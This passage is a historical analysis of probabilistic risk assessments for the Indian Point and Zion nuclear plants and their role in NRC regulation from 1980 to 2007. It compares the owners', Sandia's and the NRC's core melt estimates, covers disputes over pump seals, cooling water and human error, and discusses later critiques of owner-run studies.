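UCS concluded that either the danger was much greater than the commissioners had believed in 1980 or the numbers from risk assessments were "almost laughably imprecise". Both may be partly true, but the task force's figures deserve more distrust than the board's. The government task force's estimates, which had helped to keep the plants open, came from a brief survey. They imply about as many cancer deaths as early deaths, when cancer deaths should be far more numerous. The owners' study estimated that an accident causing at least 1,000 cancer deaths would occur at unit 2 once in 10,000 years, which averages at least 0.1 deaths a year for that unit alone. This is within a factor of about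 three of the board's figure for both units and hundreds of times the task force's. The later estimates are not fully independent, but they are fairly close to each other on cancer.

The estimated frequency of core melts was 35 times as high in 1983 as in 1980, but expected early deaths fell because the later analysts expected each melt to kill far fewer people soon after the accident. Dividing the row for early deaths by the row for core melts gives 22 early deaths per melt in 1980 and between 0.25 and 0.5 in 1983. The low estimate of early deaths therefore depended heavily on the containment analysis and the evacuation model, which reviewers had found hard to check.

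UCS also claimed that the full range of estimates covered more than five orders of magnitude, from one chance in a few thousand to one in several hundred million. It combined the bottom of the owners' range with the top of the board's, and no single team gave a range that wide. But the top of the board's range was based on what UCS called an intuitive guess by a staff witness, so nobody could say with confidence that the wider range was wrong.

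### The staff's briefings

On 5 September 1984, five years after the UCS petition, NRC staff briefed the commissioners on the risk analysis. Denton opened by saying that his 1980 order had required the owners to study ways of limiting a severe accident, but that he "didn't really request a PRA". The owners had chosen to respond with a detailed one. He also said that the staff and the owners had agreed in the fall of 1982 on what to do about the plants' main weaknesses. They had therefore settled the most important repairs in private technical discussions before the judges began to hear evidence on risk in January 1983.

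Denton told the commissioners that a plant's design affected public risk as much as the number of people nearby. Rowsome supported this with evidence that a safety system at one plant could fail 100 times as often as a similar system at another, even when both met NRC rules. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, for example, analysts had found that emergency cooling water could collect in a canal and never return to the pumps if a maintenance worker left drain valves closed. If design can change the risk by a factor of 100 and population by a factor of 10, a rule based on population alone will miss some of the most dangerous plants.

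This was a better answer to Paris and Shon than the legal objections were, but it required a regulator to know which plants had the good designs. That is much harder to determine than how many people live near a plant, and the knowledge came from risk studies whose precision was in dispute.

Asselstine questioned Rowsome closely about the valve rupture that would let reactor water bypass the containment, asking whether someone could open the two valves by mistake. Rowsome said that nobody could reach them while the reactor was running, that workers locked out the power to their motors, and that an electronic interlock would keep them from opening even if the power came on. The motors might also be too weak to lift the valves against the pressure. Asselstine concluded that this left only the failure of the valves themselves, and Rowsome agreed. Denton was less comfortable. In the first results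 from a risk study of Millstone 3, in Connecticut, this kind of accident accounted for 98 percent of the plant's total risk, and he knew of no plant that had completely solved the problem.

The two men disagreed more about human error. Rowsome explained that the analysts could not model a whole crew becoming convinced of the wrong explanation for what was happening, or the kind of improvisation that had saved the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama during a fire in 1975. He did not think this mattered much to the final risk, because the accidents that threatened the public already involved so many failures that the operators could do little harm or good. When Asselstine asked whether confused operators had been a very big contributor at Three Mile Island, Rowsome said they had been the principal mechanism.

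Three Mile Island partly supports both Asselstine and Rowsome. Operators who misunderstood the accident turned it into a partial melt, as Asselstine implied. The containment then held and little radioactive material reached the public, as Rowsome's argument would predict. But one accident is a weak justification for leaving out a kind of error that had already caused the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power.

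Rowsome also acknowledged other gaps. He praised the owners' study as pioneering in many respects, but called its treatment of failures in support systems, such as cooling water and instrument air, a weak spot. Sandia had found the missing pipe break in this area. None of the analyses covered design errors that did not appear in drawings or test records. If the containment fans always failed during a melt, most measures of risk would double or triple. The staff and the owners had both assumed that a loss of cooling would always make the pump seals fail, but Rowsome thought the real chance was probably 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

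The staff briefed the commissioners again on 2 October. Con Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York agreed with the staff in their *Licensees' Comments on September 5, 1984 Commission Meeting Regarding Indian Point*, and again after the October meeting. UCS wrote that the September briefing had only repeated the staff's testimony and that it was time for a decision.

### The decision of 1985

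The commissioners approved their decision (CLI-85-6) on 25 April 1985, and it was signed on 7 May. The reactors stayed open, and their owners did not have to install filtered vents. Chilk (1985), in *Staff Requirements*, listed the work that the commissioners assigned to the NRC staff:

- study whether high winds could damage unit 2's diesel generator and control buildings, and whether debris from nearby structures could hit those buildings or the tank that holds its reserve of feedwater
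- follow research and experience with filtered vents, to judge whether they might be useful at Indian Point
- cancel the special requirements in Denton's order of February 1980, except those that other rules or licence conditions also imposed
- report within 60 days, after consulting the Federal Emergency Management Agency, on emergency planning at Indian Point and on whether officials had corrected the deficiencies identified in the proceeding

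The first task came out of the dispute over hurricanes at unit 2, the subject on which Sandia's draft had differed most from the owners' study. A hurricane rule was already in place, and the commissioners now wanted to know how much the buildings could withstand. This was a sensible use of an uncertain estimate, because the answer could lead to improvements at the plant even if nobody ever settled the frequency of a core melt.

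None of the four tasks applied Paris and Shon's principle that risk should fall as potential consequences rise. Continuing to monitor research on vents left open the possibility of new equipment but required nothing of the owners.

The third task changed the owners' position most. According to UCS, neither the staff nor the owners had been able to tell the hearing how much the 1980 requirements reduced the risk. Both owners had asked Denton to relax them, and he had waited for the commissioners' decision. On 5 July 1985, based on that decision, Steven Varga of the NRC sent Consolidated Edison the formal cancellation for unit 2. The owners had entered the proceeding facing a possible shutdown and an expensive vent. They avoided both, and most of their special restrictions could now be removed. They had also repaired several serious weaknesses, most of which their own study or Sandia's review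 of it had revealed.

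## Zion after its study, 1982 to 1998

Reviewers tested the Zion study through letters and technical reports. Unlike Indian Point, Zion never had a hearing where judges examined its study and opponents questioned its analysts under oath. In September 1982 Commonwealth Edison answered a long set of reviewers' questions and sent revised sections on losses of outside power and on failures to shut the reactor down. Lentine wrote in the covering letter, which the NRC made public, that the revisions did not change the company's conclusion that the risk from these accidents was acceptably low. But another of the company's answers that year showed that an important assumption in the study was wrong.

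Sandia built on that answer in its May 1984 review of the plant analysis. Berry and colleagues called the study comprehensive and competent, but warned that their review was bound to sound negative because it looked for omissions. They raised the estimated core melt frequency about sevenfold, from 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year (1 in 19,000 years) to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ per year (1 in 2,700 years).

### The pumps that needed cooling water

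At Zion, as at Indian Point, component cooling water and the charging pumps both cooled the seals of the main reactor pumps, and the safety injection pumps could replace water that leaked through the seals.

The Zion analysts believed that the charging and injection pumps could run without component cooling water early in an accident. On that assumption, a loss of the water would melt the core only if the pumps also failed for some other reason, which made the accident too rare to matter. In 1982 the company told reviewers that both kinds of pump would fail "in a short period of time" without the water. The accident would then unfold much like the cooling-water pipe break that Sandia had found at Indian Point. Zion had two charging pumps for each reactor instead of three, so the seals would lose all cooling after about 10 minutes. Half an hour later the seals would start to leak 1,200 gallons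 a minute, and the injection pumps would start but soon fail for lack of the same cooling water. The core would melt unless somebody restored cooling to those pumps within about 45 minutes.

To estimate the frequency, Sandia started with the study's own figure for a complete loss of component cooling water, 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The study also listed 30 sections of pipe whose rupture would drain the system, each with a break frequency of 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour:

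30 × 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 8,760 hours = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

Sandia gave the operators an even chance of isolating a break and refilling the system in time, which leaves 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. It assumed that the remaining losses, 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, came from failures of the three running pumps, and that operators would respond by starting the two spare ones. The chance that at least one spare would not start, usually because it was out for maintenance, was 6.6 percent:

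7.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.066 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

The two parts add up to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Berry and colleagues rounded this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or once in 5,000 years, because they thought the analysis too conjectural to justify a second significant digit.

The mechanism is much better established than the number, because the plant's owner had confirmed that the pumps would fail. No plant in the study's database had ever completely lost its component cooling water. The study used the same mean, 9.4 × 10⁻⁴, for five other rare events, including large pipe breaks and a loss of service water, so the figure seems to be what its statistical method produced for events that had hardly ever happened. Another page of the study gave 5.37 × 10⁻³ for the same loss of cooling water. Sandia assumed that the lower figure was correct. The higher one would have raised Sandia's result to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴.

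### Sandia's list of accidents

Sandia identified 14 accident sequences that dominated either the core melt frequency or one of the plant damage states. Only five of them were on the study's list of leading accidents.

| Accident | Sequences | Core melts per 100,000 reactor-years | On the study's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of component cooling water | 1 | 20 | No |
| Loss of outside power, then of component cooling water | 5 | 12 | No |
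| Small pipe break, then failure of recirculation cooling | 1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Medium or large pipe break, then failure of emergency cooling | 3 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Failure of one direct-current circuit, then of auxiliary feedwater | 1 | 0.7 | No |
| Earthquake that cuts off all alternating current | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Loss of outside power, then of auxiliary feedwater | 2 | 0.2 | No |

The small pipe break, which had ranked first in the study, kept its original frequency but dropped to fifth. Accidents involving component cooling water made up nearly 90 percent of the new total.

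Most of the added melts were early ones in which the containment's fans and sprays would still work. The frequency of this group rose from 1.5 to 33 per 100,000 reactor-years, while the other groups stayed within a factor of two of the study's figures. In the study's containment analysis, only 1 such melt in 10,000 causes a serious release, so the increase would hardly affect the public. The NRC staff's containment analysis for Indian Point gave such melts about a one in five chance of breaching the containment, which would make the increase more serious.

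Sandia also found an accident that would cause a serious release even under the study's containment analysis. If outside power stayed off for more than eight hours and the fans and sprays also failed, the core would melt with nothing to cool the containment. Sandia estimated that this would happen 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per year, nearly as often as the study's main earthquake sequence, which had been the largest source of serious releases. Adding this accident would almost double the frequency of such releases.

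Results per reactor also did not show the risk of both cores melting together. Zion's two units shared one component cooling water system, so its failure could melt both cores. Sandia allowed for the times when one unit was already shut down, and its figures for double melts add up to about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. By this estimate, more than half of the core melts at either unit would be accompanied by a melt at the other.

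### How many pumps the plant needed

All these results depend on success criteria, which define the minimum equipment that must work for a safety function to succeed. The two units shared five component cooling pumps and six service water pumps. Service water cooled the diesel generators and removed heat from the component cooling water, so losing either system could cause the same seal leak.

The study had assumed that one component cooling pump would protect the seals and that the station needed three service water pumps. Sandia assumed two of each. It agreed that one component cooling pump might be enough if operators cut off the flow to the plant's used-fuel pool, but it found no instruction to do so in Zion's procedures. For service water, Sandia relied on the plant's safety analysis report. The company replied that Sandia had misread the report's figure, which was two pumps for each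 unit under licensing rules, and that three for the whole station was realistic.

Some probabilities depend heavily on the criterion for how many pumps the plant needs. For a loss of outside power in which the diesels supplied all of unit 1's emergency circuits, Sandia put the chance that too few component cooling pumps would start at 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ if the plant needed two and 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ if it needed one. The company's criterion for service water had the opposite effect. With none of unit 1's emergency circuits powered, the chance of losing service water was about 1 percent if the plant needed two pumps and 20 percent if it needed three.

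When Sandia recalculated everything with the company's two criteria, accidents that began with a loss of outside power and led to a loss of component cooling water became unimportant, and similar accidents involving service water replaced them. The combined frequency of the five affected sequences fell from 12 to 7 per 100,000 reactor-years, and Sandia judged the frequencies of the plant damage states to be about the same as before. The company's answer on service water raised the estimated risk, so it was not simply choosing whatever lowered it. But nearly three years after the study came out, Zion's staff were still re-examining how many pumps the plant needed, and Sandia warned that its frequencies might change as a result.

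The reviewers also objected that the study had treated as negligible the chance that one cause would disable several component cooling pumps at once. For an accident that begins with a pipe break, Sandia calculated a chance of about 1 in 100 billion that unrelated faults would stop too many pumps. Including shared causes, such as the same maintenance error on every pump, raised the chance to about 1 in a million. Even the higher figure was too small to affect the total, but a 100,000-fold increase from allowing for one kind of dependence gives little confidence in the original calculation.

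### Pessimistic assumptions that Sandia removed

Some of the study's assumptions had counted against the owner. The study did not include the main feedwater system as a way to remove heat after a shutdown, although operators might well restart it. Sandia included this option in many sequences and gave it a 1 in 100 chance of failure.

The company had also changed the plant. Operators now kept the block valves in front of the reactor's relief valves open instead of closed. This made it easier to cool the core by feed and bleed. It also reduced the danger from emergency pumps starting by mistake, because the relief valves would open before the larger safety valves, and operators could close the block valves if a relief valve stuck open. Sandia cut its estimates of the frequency of two accidents of that kind at least tenfold.

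A failure to shut down after a loss of main feedwater had ranked fifth in the study, at 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Sandia lowered the estimate to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ because the company had said that a separate circuit would stop the turbine, which would otherwise quickly use up the water in the steam generators. Sandia did not check this claim against the wiring diagrams.

### What could change the total

Berry and colleagues recalculated their results with several of the doubtful assumptions changed:

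| Assumption | Effect on Sandia's estimate |
|---|---|
| The reactor pump seals do not leak when they lose cooling | Total core melt frequency falls about tenfold |
| Feed and bleed does not work | Early melts with containment cooling rise 48 percent |
| The separate turbine circuit does not work | Total core melt frequency doubles |
| Fires are as dangerous as a rough upper estimate suggests | Early melts without containment cooling rise up to sevenfold |
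| Nobody tests the pump room coolers | Total core melt frequency rises up to 50 times |

If the seals held, the reactor would keep its water and would not need the injection pumps. A steam-driven feedwater pump could then remove the heat through the steam generators, even without alternating current. The total would fall to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, slightly below the study's original figure. Sandia suspected, for the same reasons as at Indian Point, that the seals might hold, but it still assumed a leak because it had too little evidence about the Westinghouse seals at Zion.

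The room coolers were a more practical matter. Many of Zion's pumps stood in small rooms that would overheat without fans and cooling units, and the reviewers discovered that the plant's procedures did not include testing this equipment. They calculated what would happen if nobody tested it during a 40-year plant life. If each of two fans fails at a rate *w* and stays broken, the chance that both have failed by time *t* is

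(1 − e^(−wt))².

With *w* at 1 in 100,000 per hour, this chance averages 59 percent over 40 years. The residual heat removal pumps would then overheat once they began to circulate hot water after a pipe break. Since the study estimated one small pipe break every 28 years, a core melt would follow about once in 48 years. Sandia called its assumptions about the operators pessimistic, and someone might well have noticed a broken fan. Plant personnel still agreed to start testing the coolers, and Sandia assumed monthly tests in its main estimate. These inexpensive tests removed a possible danger. The study had missed it because it had no fault trees for several of the room cooling systems.

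Fire was harder to settle. Zion's cable spreading room, where cables from all over the plant came together, held the power cables for three component cooling pumps, three service water pumps and the motor-driven feedwater pumps, along with the control cables for the containment fans. Sandia borrowed the fire frequency for such rooms from the Indian Point study, 7.2 × 10⁻³ per year, and gave a fire a 5 percent chance of being large enough and in the wrong place. If it also disabled the steam-driven feedwater pump's valve, and operators failed 1 time in 10 to run the pump by hand, the result was

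7.2 × 10⁻³ × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

A similar fire that led to leaking seals added 2 × 10⁻⁵. These estimates were deliberately rough and made no allowance for anyone putting out the fire, so Sandia left fire out of its total of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ and recommended a new fire analysis.

### Commonwealth Edison's replies

The company saw a draft of the review and sent detailed comments in September 1983. Sandia accepted many of them, and printed the main remaining disagreements with its own answers in an appendix. The gap was very large for several accidents:

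| Accident | Sandia, per year | Commonwealth Edison, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of component cooling water | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Loss of outside power and cooling water, power back in 4 to 8 hours | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The same, power back in 1 to 4 hours | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Failure of one direct-current circuit, then of auxiliary feedwater | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

On the loss of cooling water, the company argued that 94 percent of pipe breaks begin as slow leaks, which operators would find and isolate. Sandia answered that the break frequency came from the Reactor Safety Study, whose analysts had already removed the slow leaks, so the company was subtracting them twice. The company also put the operators' chance of failing to recover at 4.4 percent, a figure from an analysis of a different task, taking local control of a feedwater pump. Sandia was right on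 both points, although it conceded that the break frequency was probably too high for low-pressure pipes.

The company had a stronger argument about the seals. It cited newer work suggesting that a severe leak would take about 10 hours to develop, which would give operators time to repair pumps or restore power. This contradicted its own study, which had assumed a large leak after half an hour. That assumption had added almost nothing to the estimated risk while the analysts believed the injection pumps would keep running. After the pumps were found to need cooling water, it added more than any other assumption in the analysis. Berry and colleagues kept the half-hour figure, with the NRC's agreement, until more test results were available.

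The widest disagreement was over how long a loss of outside power would last. In the industry's records, 38 percent of outages lasted more than an hour, 25 percent more than four hours and 10 percent more than eight. The study's curve gave a long outage at Zion a much lower probability. The company said that most of the recorded outages had happened at plants whose diesels were running, so restoring outside power had not been urgent, and that people would work faster to save a core. Sandia had listed this as a possible reason its own estimate was too cautious. But Zion had never lost outside power, so it had no record to support a quicker recovery, and the study gave no basis for the shape of its curve. Greater urgency might justify a severalfold reduction, but it seems unlikely to justify the thousandfold reduction in the table's second row.

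The dispute about the direct-current circuit shows how the exchange improved the analysis. The company admitted the study had missed that the same circuit served a feedwater pump and one of the two relief valves needed for feed and bleed, so its failure weakened both ways of cooling the core. The company then pointed out that operators had always restored such circuits quickly, and Sandia cut its estimate from 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁶.

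The company wanted a further sixfold cut because it said the study's failure rate covered six circuits and only one mattered. Sandia refused because Zion's records showed about 8 failures in 33 circuit-years, close to the study's rate for a single circuit. Sandia also noticed that losing this circuit set off a control room alarm indicating that the steam-driven feedwater pump had failed to start. The plant's procedure told operators that the alarm was false, but in this accident the pump would in fact have failed to start.

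### The earthquake estimates

Sandia's consultants John Reed and Martin McCann checked the study's earthquake figure of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ core melts per year by recombining its hazard and fragility curves. The full set of curves gave 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. One table in the study gave 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, apparently because some of its hazard values were wrong. Another Sandia consultant had called the study's upper limit on ground acceleration highly unusual, but when Reed and McCann removed it, the result rose only to 6.8 × 10⁻⁶. They accepted the study's mean as reasonable but thought its range of uncertainty much less reliable.

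Meanwhile, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was using Zion as the model plant for a large NRC-funded programme on earthquake risk. Its engineers finished their assessment of Zion in October 1982 and published it in November 1983. They used event trees based on the plant's safety systems to trace seven kinds of accident that an earthquake could start, from a rupture of the reactor vessel to ordinary shutdowns. They treated all variation in the strength of equipment as random, whereas the owner's analysts separated random variation from their own lack of knowledge.

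Livermore's work was funded separately, but it was not a fully independent check on the owner's estimate. Reed and McCann pointed out that the same engineers had supplied the fragility data for both projects. If those engineers had misjudged how much shaking a pump or wall could survive, both results would probably contain the mistake. The Livermore programme also covered only earthquakes, so it could not settle the dispute about ordinary losses of cooling water.

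### The government's own study of Zion

The NRC examined that dispute more fully in NUREG-1150, its programme of risk studies of five plants, completed in 1990. The programme's analysts published a first version of the Zion work in October 1986, then redid much of it in response to reviewers. The final version, *Analysis of core damage frequency*, estimated the mean frequency of core damage from accidents starting inside unit 1 at 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. Leaks from the reactor pump seals were the largest contributor.

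NUREG-1150's figure excludes earthquakes and fires at Zion, so a fair comparison has to remove them from the other estimates too:

| Study of Zion | Who paid | Melts or core damage from causes inside the plant, per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Zion study, 1981 | Commonwealth Edison | 4.2 |
| Sandia's review, 1984 | NRC | 36 |
| NUREG-1150, 1990 | NRC | 34 |

The owner's mean lies well below the bottom of the government's range. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because a core can be damaged without melting completely. The range is also incomplete, because it reflects the statistical treatment of only six issues. The close match between the two government figures is partly luck, because Sandia's calculation was so conjectural. But the later analysts modelled the plant in much more detail, and they too found that the main danger came from the seals.

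The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in its comparison of the five plants that experts had not fully recognised pump seal failures and dependencies between systems at the time of the Reactor Safety Study, and had learned about them from later risk studies and from running the plants. Rasmussen's government-funded team had therefore overlooked much the same danger as the owner's analysts.

The programme also calculated the harm that accidents at Zion could cause to people nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that Zion's risk from accidents starting inside the plant was of the same order as the Reactor Safety Study had estimated for Surry. The new estimate for Surry was generally lower than the old one, and lower than Zion's. In 1982 Klopp had used the owner's study to argue that the NRC should stop singling Zion out, and these results gave that argument less support.

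Commonwealth Edison eventually committed to changing the plant. After two outside committees had reviewed a draft of NUREG-1150, the NRC staff concluded that the final version should take account of the company's commitments. An NRC appendix has a section on the upgrade of Zion's service water and component cooling water. The most such work could have done was rule out a seal leak entirely. Sandia's calculation without the leak indicates that the total would then have fallen by nearly nine-tenths, to about the level the company had claimed in 1981.

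### The closure

Zion closed for economic reasons that had little to do with any of these estimates. Unit 2 shut down in September 1996 for refuelling. In February 1997 an operator at unit 1 mishandled the control rods during a shutdown, and neither reactor ran again. Commonwealth Edison announced in January 1998 that it would close the station permanently. The steam generators needed replacing, and the company did not expect to recover the cost before the operating licences ran out in 2013, because Illinois was opening its electricity market to competition.

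Zion's two reactors had no core melt in fewer than 50 reactor-years of combined operation. The chance of that was about 98 percent under Sandia's estimate of core-melt frequency and 99.7 percent under the owner's, so Zion's entire operating history provided almost no evidence about which estimate was better.

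## How operators' own risk studies became part of nuclear regulation, 1984 to 2026

In September 1984, while the commissioners were still deciding about Indian Point, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a reference document on how it could use probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) like the owners'. The agency advised giving more weight to what a PRA shows about a plant's design and operation than to the exact size of its numbers. Its researchers thought PRA useful for ranking safety problems and judging particular plants, but poorly suited to a rule that an estimated frequency must stay below a strict limit. Regulators were to weigh a PRA alongside other evidence, including the results of peer reviews.

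The researchers also reported that published core melt frequencies for American plants ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per year, and that the leading accidents differed greatly between plants that all met the same rules. Yet they expected that most regulatory uses would not need a PRA of the plant concerned. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their findings, because studies of other plants are unlikely to reveal a danger specific to one plant, such as the cooling water pipes that Sandia thought might be the main danger at Indian Point 3.

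### A study of every plant

In November 1988 the NRC asked every licensee, in Generic Letter 88-20, to carry out an "individual plant examination", a search for weak points that could lead to a severe accident. Licensees could choose their own method, and all of them chose a PRA, according to *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum 2000). A June 1991 supplement extended the request to earthquakes, fires, high winds and other external events.

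Every owner now paid for a study of its own plant, as the owners of Zion and Indian Point had done, but few of the new studies got as much scrutiny. NRC staff reviewed whether each owner had searched competently for vulnerabilities and did not try to confirm the frequencies in its study. Owners also decided for themselves what counted as a "vulnerability".

The examinations were meant partly to help licensees understand their plants' most likely severe accidents, which was a good reason to have the owners do the work. Consolidated Edison also wanted to train its own staff to use the results. A national laboratory might have produced a more neutral estimate, but much of the knowledge would have stayed with the laboratory's analysts.

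### Indian Point 2 after 1982

Consolidated Edison built its examinations on the 1982 study. It updated the plant model in 1989 with later equipment changes and failure records, and reported on failures inside the plant in August 1992. *Individual Plant Examination of External Events for Indian Point Unit No. 2* (1995) then covered external events again, and its team included people who had worked on them for the 1982 study.

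| Core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, unit 2 | Study as published, March 1982 | Study as amended by 1983 | Examination of 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 14 | 0.8 | 1.5, or 1.1 after a repair |
| Fires | 20 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wind | 4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The company compared its 1995 results with the amended study and correctly called them consistent. That comparison leaves out a much larger change that came earlier. The three estimates together fell from 38 to 6 per 100,000 reactor-years between March 1982 and the second amendment, then barely changed for 12 years. They fell while Sandia, the NRC staff and the plants' opponents were examining the study and the owner was agreeing to repairs such as padding between buildings and new power connections. The totals alone do not show how much of the drop came from safer equipment and how much from revised calculations.

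Sandia's draft had put the wind figure at 56, and the owner responded by commissioning a closer analysis, which became part of the second amendment. In 1995 the team checked that analysis against recent weather data and used it again. At least in the owner's model, the largest disagreement of 1982 therefore ended with a figure close to the owner's first one.

For earthquakes, Consolidated Edison had to use hazard curves specified for the examination, which were higher than its old ones. The company thought the higher curves were the main reason its estimate rose. The requirement removed the choice of earthquake estimates that Sandia's consultant had disputed in 1982. The team inspected the plant in far more detail than for the original study. Its inspections led to a stronger anchorage for a tank in the component cooling water system, and this change cut the earthquake estimate by a quarter.

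The company had employees from outside the project and a group of recognised industry experts review the work. It reported no vulnerabilities but listed several possible improvements.

### Risk results as grounds for changing a licence

In August 1995 the commissioners adopted a policy statement under which the NRC should use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement its older rules. They also wrote that the calculations should be as realistic as practicable and the supporting data publicly available.

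Three years later the NRC explained in Regulatory Guide 1.174 how a licensee could use risk results to support a change to its licence. Under the guide, an increase in core damage frequency (the usual later term for core melt frequency) is very small and normally acceptable if it is below 1 in a million per year. An increase of up to 1 in 100,000 per year may be acceptable if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 per year. The licensee must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several layers of protection. The NRC intended the limits to be applied flexibly, but they gave absolute numbers more influence than researchers had recommended in 1984.

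An invented example shows how such a case works. A standby pump fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, and nobody notices until the next test. On average the fault has existed for half the interval between tests, so the chance that the pump is broken when needed is about

monthly tests: 0.00001 × 730 / 2 = 0.0037

quarterly tests: 0.00001 × 2,190 / 2 = 0.0110.

Suppose that once in 10,000 years the plant gets into a state where this pump alone prevents a core melt. Testing the pump quarterly then adds 0.0073 × 1/10,000, or about 7 in 10 million, to the yearly chance of a core melt, which counts as a very small increase. If the analysts have missed a shared weakness and the plant gets into that state once in 1,000 years, the increase is ten times larger and no longer counts as very small.

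The owners' reason for wanting a low risk estimate had changed since 1982, when it helped them argue against a filtered vent. By 2000 a low estimate could save them money on routine work. Lochbaum cites the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, where the NRC let the owner test certain valves every ten years instead of every two.

### The critique of 2000

David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the studies were too poor for this purpose. Much of his case rested on comparing plants that should have had similar results. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas were Westinghouse plants built from the same blueprints, yet the estimated chance that a flood in the same electrical room would damage the core was ten times as high at Callaway. The Tennessee Valley Authority first estimated one core melt in 3,030 years at Watts Bar, then revised this to one in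 12,500. Lochbaum took the change as evidence that the utility had tampered with the inputs until the result met the NRC's goal. It may also have been an honest correction, but an outsider could not easily tell.

At Indian Point, unit 3's estimate was 27.3 percent higher than unit 2's. Unit 3's owner replied that the two teams had used different methods and that the results were basically similar. Part of the gap may reflect what each owner counted, since Consolidated Edison, unit 2's owner, had put off analyzing internal floods until 1995. The gap is also much smaller than the factor of three that the NRC expected between competent analysts, so the Callaway comparison is much better evidence of a problem.

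Lochbaum also tested one claim against experience. Pennsylvania Power & Light had estimated that a backup shutdown system at its boiling water reactors would fail 1 time in 16,666. In 1998 the owner of Big Rock Point, in Michigan, reported that a severed pipe had left the equivalent system there useless for 13 to 18 years. Fifteen years without the system in 1,000 reactor-years at similar plants is an average unavailability of 1.5 percent, 250 times the company's figure. Big Rock Point was an old plant and may not be a fair guide to newer ones, but a calculation built from the failure rates of pumps and valves can easily miss a fault of that kind.

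The NRC had already conceded one of Lochbaum's points at a meeting in January 1999. Lochbaum told the commissioners that risk studies did not allow for design errors, and Ashok Thadani, the NRC's director of research, agreed that this was a "recognized weakness". Thadani said, however, that analysts cannot treat a design error as random, because a plant either has one or does not. That reply seems inconsistent with Kaplan and Garrick's view of probability as a degree of confidence, since people can be more or less confident that a plant has a hidden error.

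The 1984 researchers thought that records of frequent failures should already include the effects of design errors, but that records of rare failures probably would not. This weakens Lochbaum's claim that the studies assumed perfect plants, but does not answer it for rare accidents, which matter most.

### Four checks on an owner's study

Lochbaum complained that the NRC had no quality standard for a PRA. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one in 2002, and later editions, prepared with the American Nuclear Society, added fires, earthquakes and other external events. The NRC endorsed the standard with some reservations. The standard specifies what an analysis must cover but mostly lets analysts choose the method. For example, they must search the support systems for failures that could start an accident, and must include failures with a common cause. Had the standard existed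 when the studies were done, it should have led the Indian Point team to the cooling water pipe break that its study omitted, and the Zion team to the shared maintenance errors that might disable several cooling pumps, but it would not have corrected a mistaken belief about how a pump behaves.

Peer review is better at catching that kind of mistake. A team of about half a dozen people, mostly risk analysts from other utilities and consulting firms, spends about a week checking a plant's PRA against the standard, and the owner must then deal with the team's findings. An engineer from another Westinghouse plant might well have known that Zion's charging and injection pumps would soon fail without cooling water, which the Zion study missed. But reviewers from the industry may share its mistaken beliefs, and they may be lenient because they know that colleagues from elsewhere will one day review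 their own plants.

NRC staff rely heavily on these reviews. When a licensee applies for a risk-based change, the staff usually concentrate on the reviewers' findings and the assumptions that matter most to the application. They can also audit the model by reading the supporting files and questioning the analysts. An audit can catch differences between the model and the plant, such as the modification that the Indian Point owners had counted and then postponed, or the room coolers that nobody was testing at Zion. But auditors examine only a sample, and the public sees little of what they read.

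The NRC also has its own simplified models of all operating plants, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, built by the Idaho National Laboratory. When inspectors find a fault, analysts can put it into the plant's model and estimate how much it raised the risk without depending on the licensee's calculation. Because the models use common industry data, comparing Zion's study with them would have exposed its unusually optimistic curve for how quickly outside power would return. Analysts are less likely to find a pipe or dependency that the licensee has overlooked, because much of the models' information about each plant comes from the licensee.

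An early use of SPAR methods raised doubts about how the owners' studies treated human error. Researchers at the Idaho laboratory analysed 20 events at operating plants and found that human performance contributed on average more than 90 percent of each event's importance, according to Lochbaum. In the owners' studies it accounted for 5 to 8 percent of the risk. The two figures measure different things, and events that attract study probably involve more mistakes than usual. But the researchers also found that the owners' models left out most of the kinds of error they had seen, and these caveats do less to explain that. In 1984 Rowsome had told the commissioners that such gaps probably mattered little to the final risk.

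### Indian Point's licence renewal and closure

Entergy, a power company that had bought both Indian Point reactors, applied in April 2007 to run them for 20 more years. Its estimates, which Thompson (2007), in *Risk-Related Impacts from Continued Operation of the Indian Point Nuclear Power Plants*, reproduced, were much lower than those of 1982:

| Core melts or core damage per 100,000 reactor-years | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
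|---|---|---|
| Owners' study, March 1982, all causes | 48 | 19 |
| Entergy, 2007, all causes | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Entergy, 2007, failures inside the plant only | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Unit 3 had the higher estimate for failures inside the plant in 1982 and again in the examinations of the 1990s, but by 2007 unit 2's estimate was more than 50 percent higher than unit 3's.

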